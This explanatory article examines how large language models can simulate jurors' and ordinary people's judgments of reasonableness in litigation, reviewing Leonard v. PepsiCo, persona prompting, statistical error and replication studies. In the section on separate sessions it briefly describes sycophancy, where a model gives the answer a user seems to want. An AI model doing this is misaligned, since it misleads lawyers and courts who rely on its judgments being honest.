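# Simulated Judgments in Court: Using AI to Preview How Judges and Juries Will Receive an Argument

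## Why courts and litigants try to guess what ordinary people will think

A simulated judgment is a verdict, rating or opinion that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives when asked to answer as a particular person or group would. Some legal scholars and companies want to use such judgments in litigation. A judge could use them to check a hunch about how ordinary people see a matter, and a lawyer could use them to test an argument before real jurors hear it. Although the tool is recent, guessing what others would think is already routine in American courts, because many legal rules depend on the views of people other than the judge.

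The 1999 federal case *Leonard v. PepsiCo* is a favorite teaching example. PepsiCo let customers trade "Pepsi Points" for merchandise, and its television commercial showed a T-shirt for 75 points, a leather jacket for 1,450 and a Harrier fighter jet for 7,000,000. Customers could buy points for ten cents each, so John Leonard raised about $700,000 and ordered the jet, which cost roughly $23 million. PepsiCo returned his check, and Judge Kimba Wood decided the resulting case without a trial. *Contracts Class Simulation* (Mark, 2024) reprints her opinion for a contracts class.

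Judge Wood had to decide how an objective, reasonable person would have understood PepsiCo's advertisement, because under contract law an advertisement can be an offer only if such a person would have taken it as one. Neither PepsiCo's private intention nor Leonard's private belief counted. This *reasonable person* is a hypothetical figure of ordinary sense whom courts use as a standard in many fields. In a negligence case, for instance, jurors ask whether the defendant took the care that such a person would have taken. The *reasonable consumer* is the same figure in the role of a shopper. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, points out that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, adjusts this standard to the audience, so when a company aims an advertisement at children, the Commission asks how a reasonable child would understand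 it.

Procedural rules add another imaginary person, the *reasonable juror*. Leonard's case ended in summary judgment, a ruling that decides a civil case before trial. A judge may grant it only if no rational fact-finder, usually a jury, could decide for the other side. The judge is therefore predicting what jurors could decide, and it is not enough that most of them would probably agree with the judge. A judge who dismisses a consumer's complaint at the start, because no sensible shopper could have been misled by the label, makes much the same prediction with less evidence.

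Leonard argued that a federal judge comes from a narrow slice of American society and that his claim belonged before a jury that included members of the "Pepsi Generation". Judge Wood answered that courts commonly decide how a reasonable person would have understood something. She then explained why the commercial itself showed that it was a joke: no school would provide landing space for a student's fighter jet, the boy flies without a helmet, and $700,000 for such a plane is too good to be true. Leonard also wanted evidence from PepsiCo about its test-marketing and other viewers' responses. Judge Wood refused, reasoning that even if other people had also taken the commercial for an offer, that would not make the belief any more or less reasonable.

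Besides her finding about viewers, Judge Wood held that an advertisement is ordinarily not an offer, and that there was no signed writing of the kind New York law requires for a sale of that size. The Second Circuit affirmed for substantially her reasons in *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* (2000). The finding about viewers is the part that troubles critics. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, asks what tools Judge Wood had for knowing what the teenagers PepsiCo was addressing would think. She had her own intuition, and he cites research suggesting that people who interpret contracts tend to assume that everyone else reads them the same way.

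### Real people or an ideal person

Whether that is a serious complaint depends on what the reasonable person is supposed to be. If a legal test asks what people actually think or do, it is a *descriptive standard*, and a judge's guess can be factually wrong. A poll could not prove the judge wrong under a *normative standard*, which asks what people ought to think or do.

Lawyers have never settled whether reasonableness means what ordinary people do or what they should do. In the 1837 English case that scholars usually treat as the first appearance of the reasonable person, he was a man of ordinary prudence, which sounds descriptive. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand insisted that common prudence is usually good enough but never strictly the measure, since a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious safety device. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia 2018) collects sharper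 attacks on the descriptive view. The legal theorist Peter Westen observes that average people sometimes behave badly and must answer for it. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in a Supreme Court case about a 17-year-old suspect, mocked the idea that a court should treat the boy as the statistically average American, whom he described as a married 35-year-old white woman with a job and a high school degree.

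English lawyers traditionally call the reasonable person "the man on the Clapham omnibus", after a London bus route. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court said that testimony from actual passengers on that bus would be "beside the point". *The Nature of Reasonableness*, by Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, contrasts this with the Dutch Civil Code, under which a judge deciding what is reasonable and fair should take the general public's opinions into account.

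Jaeger (2021) remarked in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* that the scholarly debate over what "reasonable" means had always been more philosophical than empirical, but a few researchers, including Jaeger, have run experiments to find out what lay people mean by it. Tobia asked people for the average, the ideal or the reasonable amount of various things. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable. The reasonable figure also fell between the other two for many other quantities, from loan interest rates to the number of loud events a year at a football field near houses. He concluded that reasonableness is part description and part ideal.

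Tobia and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,351 people in ten countries. Each participant answered 33 questions about one of the three notions (average, ideal or reasonable). In the United States, the median reasonable answer fell between the average and the ideal, or matched one of them, on 94% of the questions. The share was similar in most other countries, but in India it was 30%, no better than chance. Counting ties as support for the theory somewhat overstates the evidence for it, but without them the share is still above half everywhere except India and Lithuania. A more basic reservation is that jurors rarely have to name a quantity; they have to decide whether a particular person did something wrong on a particular occasion. Even so, Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, still holds that reasonableness is a hybrid of the average and the ideal.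 Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula’s Unequal Inputs*, found that lay people only partly weigh costs against benefits when they judge negligence.

In a survey of more than six hundred law professors, 84% favored considering what is customary when deciding what is reasonable, 70% favored considering what is good or fair, and only 40% favored considering efficiency.

*How to make a reasonable person*, a Stanford-led study by Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, came closer to the juror's actual task. It used eleven short cases, including one about a woman who shoots her abusive husband as he attacks her, and listed fifteen features of each defendant, covering demographic facts, habits and tastes, and actions. Participants chose which features a reasonable person in the same situation would share with the defendant and which would differ. They kept 59% of the features and changed only 6%, and nearly all the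 changes were to actions. People seem to imagine a reasonable person by starting from the defendant, keeping whatever is normal, and replacing the unusual choices the defendant could have controlled.

Another fifty participants rated how far they agreed that the reasonable person should share the defendant's sex, say, or temperament. Agreement with a plain "reasonable person" averaged 68 on a 100-point scale. For versions with demographic traits it averaged 55, but that number hides a split, because many answers sat at one end of the scale or the other. The cases were few and the researchers invented or adapted all of them, so the percentages could shift with other stories. The split matters more, I[...]

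## What a simulated judgment is and how one is produced

A simulated judgment looks like what a juror might write on a form, such as "for the tenant, 5 out of 7", and a computer can produce thousands of them without recruiting anyone.

Simulating a judgment differs from the older practice of outcome prediction. Scholars have long built statistical models that forecast a court's ruling from features of the case and the judges, and Arbel cites a 2004 project that forecast Supreme Court decisions with 76% accuracy from a handful of factors. Such models learn from decided cases and predict who will win. A lawyer cannot use them to learn whether jurors would react differently if the defendant had apologized, unless the records of past cases include apologies. A simulated judgment needs no decided cases, and it should be tested by whether real people answer the same way, even if a court would rule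 otherwise.

A simulated judgment also differs from the model's own opinion on the merits. A user who asks a chatbot who should win gets an answer in its default voice, that of a well-read assistant who knows some law. A simulated reaction and the model's own opinion can be hard to tell apart. Arbel asked GPT-4.5 to suppose that it was about to buy a bicycle labeled "made in the USA", which the seller had assembled in California from a Chinese frame and American wheels and gears. The model called the label misleading, with high confidence. That one answer could reflect either a shopper's reaction or the assistant's view of the labeling rules.

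A simulated verdict has no legal force. A jury's verdict settles a dispute because the law gives it that effect, while a simulated panel's verdict is only information, like a poll. Arbel wants to keep it that way and calls such models "adjuncts, not arbiters".

### The procedure

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and what comes next depends on who is speaking. Arbel gives the example of Chris Tarrant, who hosted the British version of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* When a sentence names him as the speaker, "Is that your final answer" is much more likely to come next. A prompt that describes the speaker as a 61-year-old homeowner who leans Democratic shifts the model's predictions in the same way, though less obviously.

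The researcher begins by writing the case. Suppose a landlord has kept $1,800 of a deposit to refinish a scratched wooden floor, and the tenant replies that scratches are ordinary wear. Arbel suggests using simulated panels for disputes much like this one, since a tenant can rarely afford a mock jury of real people. The tenant has two arguments and wants to lead with the better one. Version A stresses that the floor was fifteen years old, and version B stresses that the landlord never inspected it before the tenant moved in. The rest of the account is identical in both versions.

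The next step is to write persona prompts, which tell the model whom to answer as. One of Arbel's describes Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education, an income between $75,000 and $150,000 and a Mainline Protestant faith. He gives her an IQ of 102, adds that she likely has "traditional values with a touch of progressive thoughtfulness", and instructs the model to answer from her perspective and not its own. The researcher needs hundreds of such personas, with traits chosen so that together they resemble the population being studied. In one of Arbel's sets, half the personas were women, 68% were white and the average age was about 46. For the tenant, the right population would be the people who might serve on a jury in her county. Mary Alvarez's temperament is a guess from her demographics, so the prompt introduces some stereotyping before the model reads the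 case.

A simulated panel can get the overall number nearly right while being wrong about every group in it, and matching its mix to the population can then make the total less accurate. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of the field, gives an invented example. Two groups are equally large, and 30% of one and 70% of the other favor a proposal, so true support is 50%. The model overstates support by ten points in each group, and the researcher has filled 70% of the panel with people from the less favorable group. The panel's total is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%, close to the true figure. When the researcher corrects the mix, the total rises to 60%, because the two errors had been canceling each other.

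The researcher then opens a separate session with the model for each simulated person and randomly assigns each session version A or version B. The session contains the persona, the assigned version and the questions, which might ask for a verdict, a rating from 1 to 7 and a one-sentence explanation.

Small choices about the answer format change the results. The researcher can restrict the model to a fixed list of options, or let it write freely and use software to extract the rating. In his negligence experiment, Arbel dropped the 15 answers out of 5,544 that failed a format check. The order of the options also matters. Hou and Wang describe a study in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models Census Bureau survey questions with the answer options shuffled. Many models' answers then moved toward an even split, which suggests that the original answers depended partly on the options'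 positions in the list.

The last step is to compare the groups. If 60% of the version A panel and 52% of the version B panel side with the tenant, the gap is 8 points in favor of the floor's age. A researcher with human data can check whether real people's responses shift in the same direction between the two versions (agreement in direction), and whether the shift is as large or the percentages are the same (agreement in amount). Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if the two agree in direction.

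### Separate sessions and random variation

Asking a model whether a reasonable viewer would have taken PepsiCo's commercial for an offer is a poor test, because the model has almost certainly read Judge Wood's ruling on that question. *Leonard v. PepsiCo* appears in eight of fifteen contracts textbooks, according to a count Arbel cites. Models have read a great deal of legal doctrine, so a simulated juror may recite doctrine that a real juror would not know.

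To guard against recalled law, the researcher uses new facts and looks only at the difference between versions. If the model has learned the rule that landlords pay for ordinary wear, it will favor the tenant in both versions, and that effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts one percentage from the other. This works as long as the rule affects both versions equally, which it may not. A lawyer would connect a floor's age with ordinary wear, so recalled law could increase support for the tenant in version A alone. Arbel suspects something similar in one of his own results, where the models gave the cost of a precaution more weight than lay people had.

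New facts do not help with *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to give the answer that the user seems to want. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem because volunteers often guess what an experiment is about and behave as they think the researcher expects. A model that sees both of the tenant's arguments together can infer that the user expects one to work better, and can judge them differently for that reason alone. It can also adjust its second answer to look consistent with its first.

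Running each version in a separate session prevents the model from comparing them. When a program calls a model through its developer's programming interface, each request starts with no record of earlier ones, a property engineers call *statelessness*. A model judging version B therefore can't contrast it with version A or make its two judgments consistent. Some consumer chatbots, however, now carry memories from one conversation to the next. If a lawyer spends a week discussing the tenant's case with one of these chatbots and then asks it to play a juror, the earlier conversations give it plenty of hints about which answer the lawyer wants.

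The wording of the case can still bias the results. If the account calls the landlord "a large property company" and the tenant "a single mother", every session contains the same slant, and running the sessions separately does not remove it. If only one version is slanted, the slant becomes part of the measured difference between the versions. Arbel concedes that he cannot completely rule out such effects in his own experiments.

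Because the model is stateless, a researcher can also give Mary Alvarez both versions in separate sessions, so that the panels for A and B contain exactly the same personas. Human jurors would remember the first version when they read the second. Arbel used this design when he repeated Jaeger's negligence study, with a new session for each version of the accident. Hou and Wang explain a drawback of separate sessions. A real juror who blames the tenant for one scratch is more likely to blame her for the next than other jurors of the same age, income and politics are. When a researcher asks each question in its own session, only the persona links the answers, so this extra consistency disappears. Putting all the questions into one session restores some of it, but also lets the model harmonize its answers.

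### Other ways to run a panel

The simplest variant leaves out the persona. The model answers in its default voice, and its answers vary only because it picks words with some randomness. Arbel ran his experiments with and without personas, and personas brought the models closer to human answers overall but not on every measure. The comparison is easy and worth making, because a persona is useful only if it improves the match.

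A researcher can also skip simulating individuals and ask the model directly what percentage of people would side with the tenant. Hou and Wang cite Meister and colleagues, who found that such direct estimates can be closer to the real spread of opinion than the results of repeated role-play. This method forecasts only the group's response, so the researcher cannot examine how any one simulated person's answers fit together.

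Real jurors deliberate before they reach a verdict, and some researchers simulate this by having each model juror read what the others have written. Many studies omit this step. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), for instance, questions simulated jurors one at a time, although most American courts require jurors to agree on a verdict. Simulated jurors who deliberate are no longer independent, so one juror's early mistake can spread to the other eleven. A hundred simulated juries of twelve therefore produce only a hundred independent results, and counting them as 1,200 overstates the precision.

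The most laborious method is to train the model further on real people's answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes how Cao and colleagues trained models on international survey data, which brought the output closer to real responses. Researchers can do the same with jurors' verdicts. The training helps more when its questions closely resemble the new one, and a fair test needs human answers that were not in the model's training data.

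### The tenant's two arguments, in invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. The researcher shows each version of the tenant's argument to 400 simulated people, and 60% of the first group and 52% of the second side with her. Some of that 8-point gap could be luck, because a model gives somewhat different answers each time. The usual way to measure the luck is the standard error of the gap:

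√(0.60 × 0.40 / 400 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 1 to 15 points. If the researcher runs 10,000 sessions for each version and gets the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 6.6 to 9.4 points.

This would be a great improvement in a poll of real people, but the researcher polled no real people. The calculation shows how close the researcher has come to the gap that this model, with these prompts, would produce over an unlimited number of sessions. If the model is wrong about the public, running more sessions brings the estimate closer to the wrong number.

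Suppose that real jurors would split 50% and 49% on the two versions. The model has then overstated support by ten points for version A and by three for version B. As Hou and Wang show, the error in a gap is the difference between the errors in the two percentages, so the simulated gap is 10 − 3 = 7 points too large and the true gap is one point. The interval from 400 sessions barely excludes the true gap. The interval from 10,000 sessions excludes it by a wide margin, because adding sessions narrows the interval without correcting the model's error. If the model had instead overstated support by ten points for both versions, the real figures would be 50% and 42%. Both simulated percentages would be wrong, but the gap between them would be exactly right, which is a good reason to trust a panel's comparisons more than its individual percentages.

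For a single percentage, the average squared error has two parts:

σ²/M + b²

Here M is the number of sessions, σ² measures how much the model's answers vary, and b is the distance between the model's long-run answer and the public's. More sessions reduce only the part of the error that comes from variation in the answers. Hou and Wang give an example in which the true figure is 45% and the model's is 50%. At 100 sessions, the two parts of the error are about equal. The 95% interval contains the true figure 81% of the time at 100 sessions, but only 11% of the time at 1,000.

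Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use this problem to grade models. They take questions that real people have already answered, build a widened interval from the model's first few answers to each, and keep adding answers until the intervals miss the human result too often. The number of answers at that point, corrected for the widening, estimates how many real respondents the model is worth. On 385 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, GPT-4o did best of the eight models and was worth about 58 people. On middle-school mathematics questions, where the model had to predict which students would answer correctly, every model was worth around 20 or fewer.

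With 58 people for each version, the tenant's interval would run from about −10 to 26 points, too wide to help choose an argument. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Huang and colleagues graded answers to single questions, and errors common to both versions cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Their models are also no longer the newest. Still, a simulated panel of 10,000 can be worth only a few dozen real people.

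### Silicon sampling outside the law

Social scientists had been collecting answers from language models in place of survey responses for several years before Arbel applied the practice to reasonableness. They call it *silicon sampling*, a term that *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) traces to Argyle and colleagues. Argyle's team gave GPT-3, an early language model, demographic backstories and found that it could reproduce the spread of opinion in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters.

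In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) ran four classic experiments on groups of simulated participants. Three produced the same results as with people, including Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. The fourth tested the wisdom of crowds, which depends on people making imperfect guesses. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, were more accurate than people, a fault the researchers named "hyper-accuracy distortion". This would matter in court cases that depend on what ordinary people do not know, such as the side effects of a drug or the meaning of a clause in a lease.

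In the best-known critique, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), the political scientists Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate their feelings toward eleven social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the election surveys of 2016 to 2020. But the simulated people differed from one another less than real people did, and the links between traits and opinions were often wrong. Hou and Wang report that 48% of the regression coefficients, which measure how far an opinion shifts with a trait such as age or party, differed significantly from the human ones. These errors are a problem for a judge considering summary judgment, who needs to know about possible dissenters more than about the average.

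Even the averages are less reliable on newer questions. Chapekis and colleagues gave a model three recent Pew questionnaires with nearly 300 questions in all, and Hou and Wang report that the simulated percentages missed the real ones by about 12 points on average. An error of that size would put the tenant's 60% anywhere from 48% to 72%. Pew Research Center experiments with such estimates but does not report them as findings, because it finds that they stereotype groups and understate disagreement, and because it sees asking real people as the point of polling.

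Models have done better at predicting the effect of changing a message. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gathered 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and had GPT-4 simulate the responses. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. In a second archive of 15 very large studies, the correlation fell to 0.39, roughly the same as for experts' pooled forecasts. This is the most directly relevant evidence from outside law for the tenant's choice between two arguments, though few of the messages in such studies resemble a closing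 argument.

The predicted effects were also too large on average. In the main archive, when the model predicted an effect of 10 points, the real effect averaged about 5.6. At that rate, the tenant's 8 points would become about 4.5, but she could not rely on the conversion because the exaggeration is far from uniform. Hou and Wang reanalyzed the data and found that GPT-4 overstated the effect in only 53% of comparisons. In another archive, of scenario experiments from psychology and management, the share was 68%.

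Large replication projects have found similar results. Cui and colleagues, who built the psychology and management archive, found that three models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects, meaning the overall difference that a change makes, and 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another factor. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a media psychology project that used 19,000 simulated people and reproduced 76% of main effects and 68% of all effects. These rates probably overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because published studies mostly report that something had an effect, and a model that finds effects everywhere will often be right. The weaker results on interactions also matter to the tenant if she asks whether the floor's age persuades homeowners as well as renters, because that is a question about an interaction.

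Larger models are better at reproducing experimental results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested eleven models on nine laboratory experiments about business decisions. A small version of the Chinese model Qwen failed to reproduce six of the nine, while the largest version reproduced seven. Nearly every model failed at least one, most often an experiment on how waiting times affect what customers buy.

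The most ambitious projects try to simulate particular people. A *digital twin* is a model that is given one real person's answers to many questions and then used to predict how that person would answer new ones. Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 American adults. According to Hou and Wang, the model correctly predicted 60.4% of a person's answers to a national survey from demographics alone, and 72.8% when it also had an interview and earlier survey answers. The second figure is high, given that the people themselves repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time when asked again.

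Other tests have been less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers gave twins people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people across 19 new studies. The average correlation was 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the plain model. Much of the difference from the more encouraging results may come from how performance was measured. When most people give the same answer, a model can be right most of the time by guessing that answer for everyone, but its correlation will be high only if it predicts who answers differently. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about personality questionnaires, where many models had low average errors because they stayed close to typical scores.

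A trial lawyer with the questionnaires of actual jurors might want a simulated twin of each one. The closest test of this is *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which collected 4,200 judgments from 32 people comparing pairs of chatbot replies. The study showed a model some of each person's past judgments, with the person's reasons, and asked it to predict that person's next ones. This history raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points, but the model still did not beat always guessing the person's most frequent answer. The hardest people to predict were those who often chose "neutral" and those who disagreed with the group. They may be the jurors a lawyer most needs to understand when the verdict must be unanimous.

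## How closely models match lay judgments of reasonableness

The most direct way to check a simulated judgment is to give a model the same cases that researchers have already tested on people and compare the answers. Arbel (2025) did this in *The Silicon Reasonable Person* with three experiments from law reviews, on negligence, consent and hidden fees. For a later version of the article, *The Generative Reasonable Person*, he repeated all three with newer models, and some of the results changed.

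### Negligence

In Jaeger's negligence experiment, 99 Americans recruited online acted as jurors in four short lawsuits. In each, a company had skipped a precaution that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury. For example, Dolman Transportation bought ordinary chemical-hauling trucks instead of trucks with reinforced sides, and Patrick Pendleton suffered burns in a crash.

Two facts varied. Readers learned that either 10% or 90% of firms in Dolman's position would have bought the reinforced trucks, and that the trucks would have cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra and saved society an expected $50,000. The cost comparison applies the *Hand formula*, named after Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. On a strict economic view, only the cost should matter, not what other firms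 would have done.

The jurors read a standard Delaware instruction on negligence, gave a verdict and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the two answers into a "21-point" scale, from 0 for a fully confident "not negligent" to 21 for a fully confident "negligent". Ratings averaged 15.3 when most firms took the precaution and 10.3 when few did, a gap of 4.98 points. Cost changed the ratings by only 1.1 points, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Jurors found negligence in 77% of verdicts when the precaution was common and 49% when it was rare.

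In the later version of Arbel's article, the models' ratings moved 9.71 points with how common the precaution was and 4.41 points with its cost. Common practice affected ratings more than cost did for both models and people. But the models reacted about twice as strongly as people to common practice and four times as strongly to cost. As a result, common practice had only 2.2 times the effect of cost among the models, compared with about 4.5 times among people.

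The first version tested a different set of models on the same four lawsuits, and they reacted too weakly rather than too strongly. The model closest to people, playing personas, shifted 2.6 points in response to common practice, while people shifted 5. Cost had no significant effect for most models.

Some of the exaggeration may arise because the scale combines the verdict with the juror's confidence in it. Suppose a juror switches from "not negligent" to "negligent" when the 10% becomes 90%. If the juror's confidence is 5 both times, the rating rises 11 points, from 5 to 16, but if it is 9 both times, the rating rises 19 points, from 1 to 20. Arbel observes that models tend to be overconfident, so they could produce larger shifts than people even if they change their verdicts no more often.

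He also points out that people's exact numbers vary when researchers repeat a study. The effect of common practice, for example, differed across the four experiments in Jaeger's own article.

| Who judged | Shift when 90% of others take the precaution, not 10% | Shift when the precaution is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, experiment 1 (99 participants) | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| People, experiment 2 (111 participants) | 3.0 | −0.2 |
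| People, experiment 3 (60 participants) | 4.0 | not varied |
| People, experiment 4 (53 participants) | 6.9 | not varied |
| Models, later version | 9.7 | 4.4 |

The human figures range from 3.0 to 6.9, so nobody should expect a model to match 4.98 exactly. But the models' figure is higher than all of them, including the one from the fourth experiment, which used different cases about individual defendants who misheard something, forgot something or reacted too slowly.

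The cost result is a bigger problem, since an effect that was not significant in people became significant in the models. Arbel replies that people leaned the same way and that Jaeger's study was too small to confirm it. A study of 99 people can miss a small effect, but the published statistics imply a 95% interval for the human effect of roughly −0.4 to 2.6 points, well below the models' 4.41. Jaeger's second experiment further weakens Arbel's reply. Worried that his cost difference had been too mild, Jaeger made the precaution cost either one-ninth of the expected loss or nine times the expected loss. The effect was −0.2 points (p = 0.79), and the upper end of the interval was about 1.1.

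A likelier explanation, which Arbel also suspects, is that the models are repeating law from their training data, since casebooks and treatises stress weighing costs. On this question, their answers resemble those of a juror who has studied tort law.

### Consent obtained by a lie

The consent experiment comes from *Commonsense Consent* (2020), by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys an item only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about what the item is, so the customer takes home a camera when he thought he was buying a bicycle. Sommers calls this an essential lie. In the other, the clerk describes the item truthfully but falsely claims the purchase earns points, which is a material lie.

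People thought that the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but they also thought he had consented more fully in that version. Their judgments of consent seem to depend on whether he knew what he was buying, even if he didn't care what it was.

Seven of the eight models in Arbel's later version reproduced both halves of this pattern. If each model had an even chance of doing so, the probability of seven or more succeeding would be 9 in 256, which he reports as p = 0.035. This calculation assumes the models are independent, but developers train them on much of the same internet text, so eight models probably amount to fewer than eight independent tests.

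The models again got the effect sizes wrong. They understated the consent effect by about half, with ratings bunched toward the middle of the scale. Their ratings of how much the lie mattered were instead too extreme. In the default assistant voice, about 73% of the ratings for the lie about points were 7 out of 7.

This is the most persuasive of the three replications, because the human result is odd enough that a model is unlikely to reach it by guessing what sounds sensible. However, Arbel cites a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, that consent is ineffective when a lie concerns the essential character of the act. A model that knew this rule could rank the two lies as Sommers's participants did. It therefore seems doubtful that, as Arbel argues, the pattern contradicts legal doctrine and a model reciting law would have got it wrong.

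The success is also recent. In the first version, most of the nine models got the direction wrong, rating consent as lower after the lie about points.

### A fee in the fine print

The third experiment addresses whether a model's 4 out of 7 means the same as a person's, a question that comparing two versions of a case avoids. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020), Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers described a consumer who is told, in person and on a flyer, that there is no fee. He then finds that he is charged $2.99 with each payment, as the fine print allows. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far he had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. One group consisted of 56 lay people, and another of legally trained people from Harvard and Yale.

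Lay people were what the researchers call contract formalists. They believed more strongly than the legally trained group that the fine print was binding, and they saw more consent in it, but they didn't think the fee was fair.

All eight models in Arbel's later version ranked the three ratings as lay people did, with enforceability highest, then consent, then fairness. Arbel takes this as a sign that the models have captured lay formalism. But the legally trained group produced the same ranking, as he notes, so the ranking cannot show which group a model resembles.

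To find that out, he treated each set of three average ratings as a point in space and measured the distance between points. For a model with average ratings c, f and e and a human group with ratings c′, f′ and e′, the distance is

√((c − c′)² + (f − f′)² + (e − e′)²)

Five of the eight models were closer to the lay group than to the lawyers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the lawyers. Tossing a coin for each model would give five or more lay results 36% of the time, so this split is no evidence that models in general judge like lay people. The separate ratings are more informative. On enforceability the models were close to lay people, and on consent they fell about midway between the two groups. On fairness they gave significantly lower ratings than lay people (p = 0.007), closer to the lawyers' ratings.

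Arbel also reports that 23 of the 24 model averages (eight models, three questions) fell within one standard deviation of the lay average. This is a lenient test because a standard deviation measures how far individuals typically are from their group's average, and a range that wide usually covers a good part of a 7-point scale. In the first version, some models' averages fell within one standard deviation of both groups at once.

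A judge who wanted lay opinion would therefore have to know which model to use, and the best model varied between the experiments. Mistral Medium matched lay judgments best on negligence, but its answers about the fee were closer to the lawyers'. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was the best match on the lies. Choosing well seems to require human answers to a closely similar question, and a judge who had those would have less need for the model.

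### What personas changed

Persona prompts moved the average of Arbel's models about 0.3 points closer to lay people on each of the three ratings of the fee. The overall improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Six of the eight models moved closer.

Personas mostly fixed the ceiling problem in the ratings of lies, cutting the share of top ratings for the lie about points from about 73% to 42%, but they did not reduce the compression in the consent ratings. Arbel infers that the two distortions have different causes. He attributes the ceiling to the assistant's tendency to answer in categories, as an expert would, and the compression to the training that companies add to make models safe and polite. The inference is reasonable but untested, and he suggests that future work compare models before and after that training.

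Personas can also make the match worse. In the first version, they improved the match on negligence by about 7% overall, almost entirely in the reaction to common practice. But people moved 5 points, while the closest single model moved 4.6 without a persona and the closest model with a persona moved only 2.6. In the later version, the gains on the lies varied widely between models. Arbel concludes that a persona is itself an experimental treatment, which users should test for each model and each type of question.

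### Direction and amount

Across the three experiments, Arbel's models matched the direction of effects on people's judgments much more often than their size. He concludes that simulated people can show which facts sway the public but are a poor guide to how strongly. A regulator could use them to choose the clearer of two disclosure formats, but could not rely on them to learn whether a disclosure raises average consent from 3.2 to 3.8 on a 7-point scale.

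The difference makes sense because a model can match the direction of people's judgments just by reacting to the same facts. To match their levels, it also has to use the scale as people do, expressing the same confidence and choosing the top number as readily.

Still, predicting the direction of an effect is a weaker test than it sounds, because a random guess is right half the time and some directions are obvious. Few lawyers would need a simulated panel to predict that a company looks worse when 90% of its competitors took a precaution it skipped.

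The standard also fails where people don't react at all. Arbel's models ranked cost correctly relative to custom, so a plaintiff's lawyer deciding which to stress would get the right advice. But a lawyer who asked only whether cost matters would get a clear yes, while Jaeger's jurors showed no sign of caring about it, even with an eighty-one-fold difference between the two versions. Arbel's conclusion therefore needs qualifying, because the models did better at ranking two considerations than at telling one that matters to people from one that doesn't.

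Three vignette studies are a narrow basis for generalizing. Jaeger doubts that real jurors would hear the percentages and costs stated so clearly. His averages also obscure how individuals decided. Only 24 of his 99 participants gave verdicts that fit a pure custom rule or a pure cost rule, and 42% found the defendant negligent even when both manipulated facts favored it. Something else in the stories was influencing people, and a match on the two manipulated facts does not show that models respond to the rest.

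Arbel acknowledges most of this. He tested only certain features of reasonableness and cannot say whether models have learned the others. He accepts that chance may explain some of the matches, since he tried many models, and he assumes that the original human studies were sound. He replies that the pattern recurs in three areas of law and across models from different developers, which chance would not easily produce. That is a fair argument that models follow the direction of lay judgments, but a weaker defense of any particular model, since the best one changed with the subject.

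### Twenty-five quantities

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) of Duke University tried a wider range of questions. They asked 500 people and 26 models for numbers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat or how long a traffic stop should take. Thirteen of the 25 questions came from Tobia's 2018 study of average, ideal and reasonable amounts, and the team wrote the other twelve. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. The models came from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, and each answered every question twenty times.

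The models had no personas. Like the human participants, they had to imagine making the judgment in a legal setting, and they had to reply with only a number. The study therefore compares the chatbots' default answers about what is reasonable with the public's. It is a good test of what a person gets by simply asking a chatbot, but a less direct test of a simulated juror.

The researchers ran three statistical tests comparing models' and people's answers to each of 25 questions. The spread of the answers differed significantly on 20 questions, and the overall distribution differed on 23. The models' answers were systematically higher or lower than people's on 19. Only two questions passed all three tests, one about delays to a building project and one about how many inappropriate comments a coworker may make before someone should report them.

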